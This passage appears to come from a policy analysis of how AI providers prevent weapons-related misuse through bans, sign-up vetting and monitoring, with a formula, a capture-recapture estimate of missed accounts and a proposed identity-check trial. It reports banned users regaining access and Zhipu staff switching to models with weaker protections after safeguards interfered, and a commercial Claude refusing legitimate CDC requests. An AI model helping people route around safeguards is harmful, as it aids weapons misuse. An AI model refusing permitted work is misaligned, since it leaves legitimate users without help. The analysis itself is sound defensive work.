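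Bans often came late, and some did not last. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that served virus researchers at a military institute, but the operator regained access within days. Customers also used other models. The Chinese developer of the air-defence software ran a second model on its own network. Staff at the AI company Zhipu stopped trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model after its safeguards interfered, then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model that they thought had weaker protections. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that the people the company disrupts increasingly appear to use several models.

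A rough formula shows how the two kinds of check depend on each other:

share of misuse prevented = v + (1 − v) × c × w × k

Here v is the share of dangerous customers that sign-up checks stop, c is the share of the rest that monitoring catches, w is the share of the project still unfinished when the provider bans the customer, and k is the share of banned customers who stay out. If v is 10 percent, c is 80 percent, w is 40 percent and nobody returns, the provider prevents about 39 percent of misuse. If half the banned customers return and finish their work, the share prevented falls to about 24 percent.

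Better vetting raises k as well as v, because a banned customer who wants to return has to sign up again. With v at 30 percent and k at 75 percent, the provider prevents 47 percent of misuse, even though its monitoring has not improved. All these numbers are invented, but they suggest that a provider with good monitoring and weak sign-up checks may gain more by improving the checks than the monitoring. Anthropic already combines monitoring with vetting for some customers. When its systems detect signs of abuse, they can require proof of identity and close the account if the customer fails to provide it.

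Monitoring also hinders honest customers. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A small laboratory with the same difficulty would probably wait longer for help.

Cloud providers would probably gain more by asking large or unusual customers what they are doing than by monitoring them. Microsoft measured an intelligence unit's storage for years without discovering what it held.

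### What data would settle it

Providers could start by publishing, for each weapons case, when the customer signed up, first made a forbidden request and was banned, and whether the customer came back. These dates would supply w and k. Anthropic gives partial dates for the drone swarm and none for the other five weapons cases.

To estimate c, a provider has to learn something about the misuse it missed. One method, borrowed from wildlife counts, is to compare the accounts that the provider's software flags with those that outside partners report. If the software flags 60 weapons accounts, partners report 40, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 12, or 200. The two lists contain 88 different accounts, so about 112 would remain undetected. The method assumes that the two sources are independent. If both tend to find the most obvious cases, the true total is higher than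 the estimate. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, partners and public information as sources, so Anthropic may already have the records for such a comparison.

A provider could directly measure the effect of sign-up checks by requiring identity documents from a random half of new customers, monitoring both halves equally, and comparing how many it later bans for weapons work. The experiment would have to be large because such work is rare. If 10 in a million unchecked customers and 5 in a million checked ones were later banned, the provider would need nearly five million customers in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. The largest providers have enough users for this. They could get an answer sooner by counting false accounts used for copying, which are far more common, but checks that stop copying may not stop weapons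 work.
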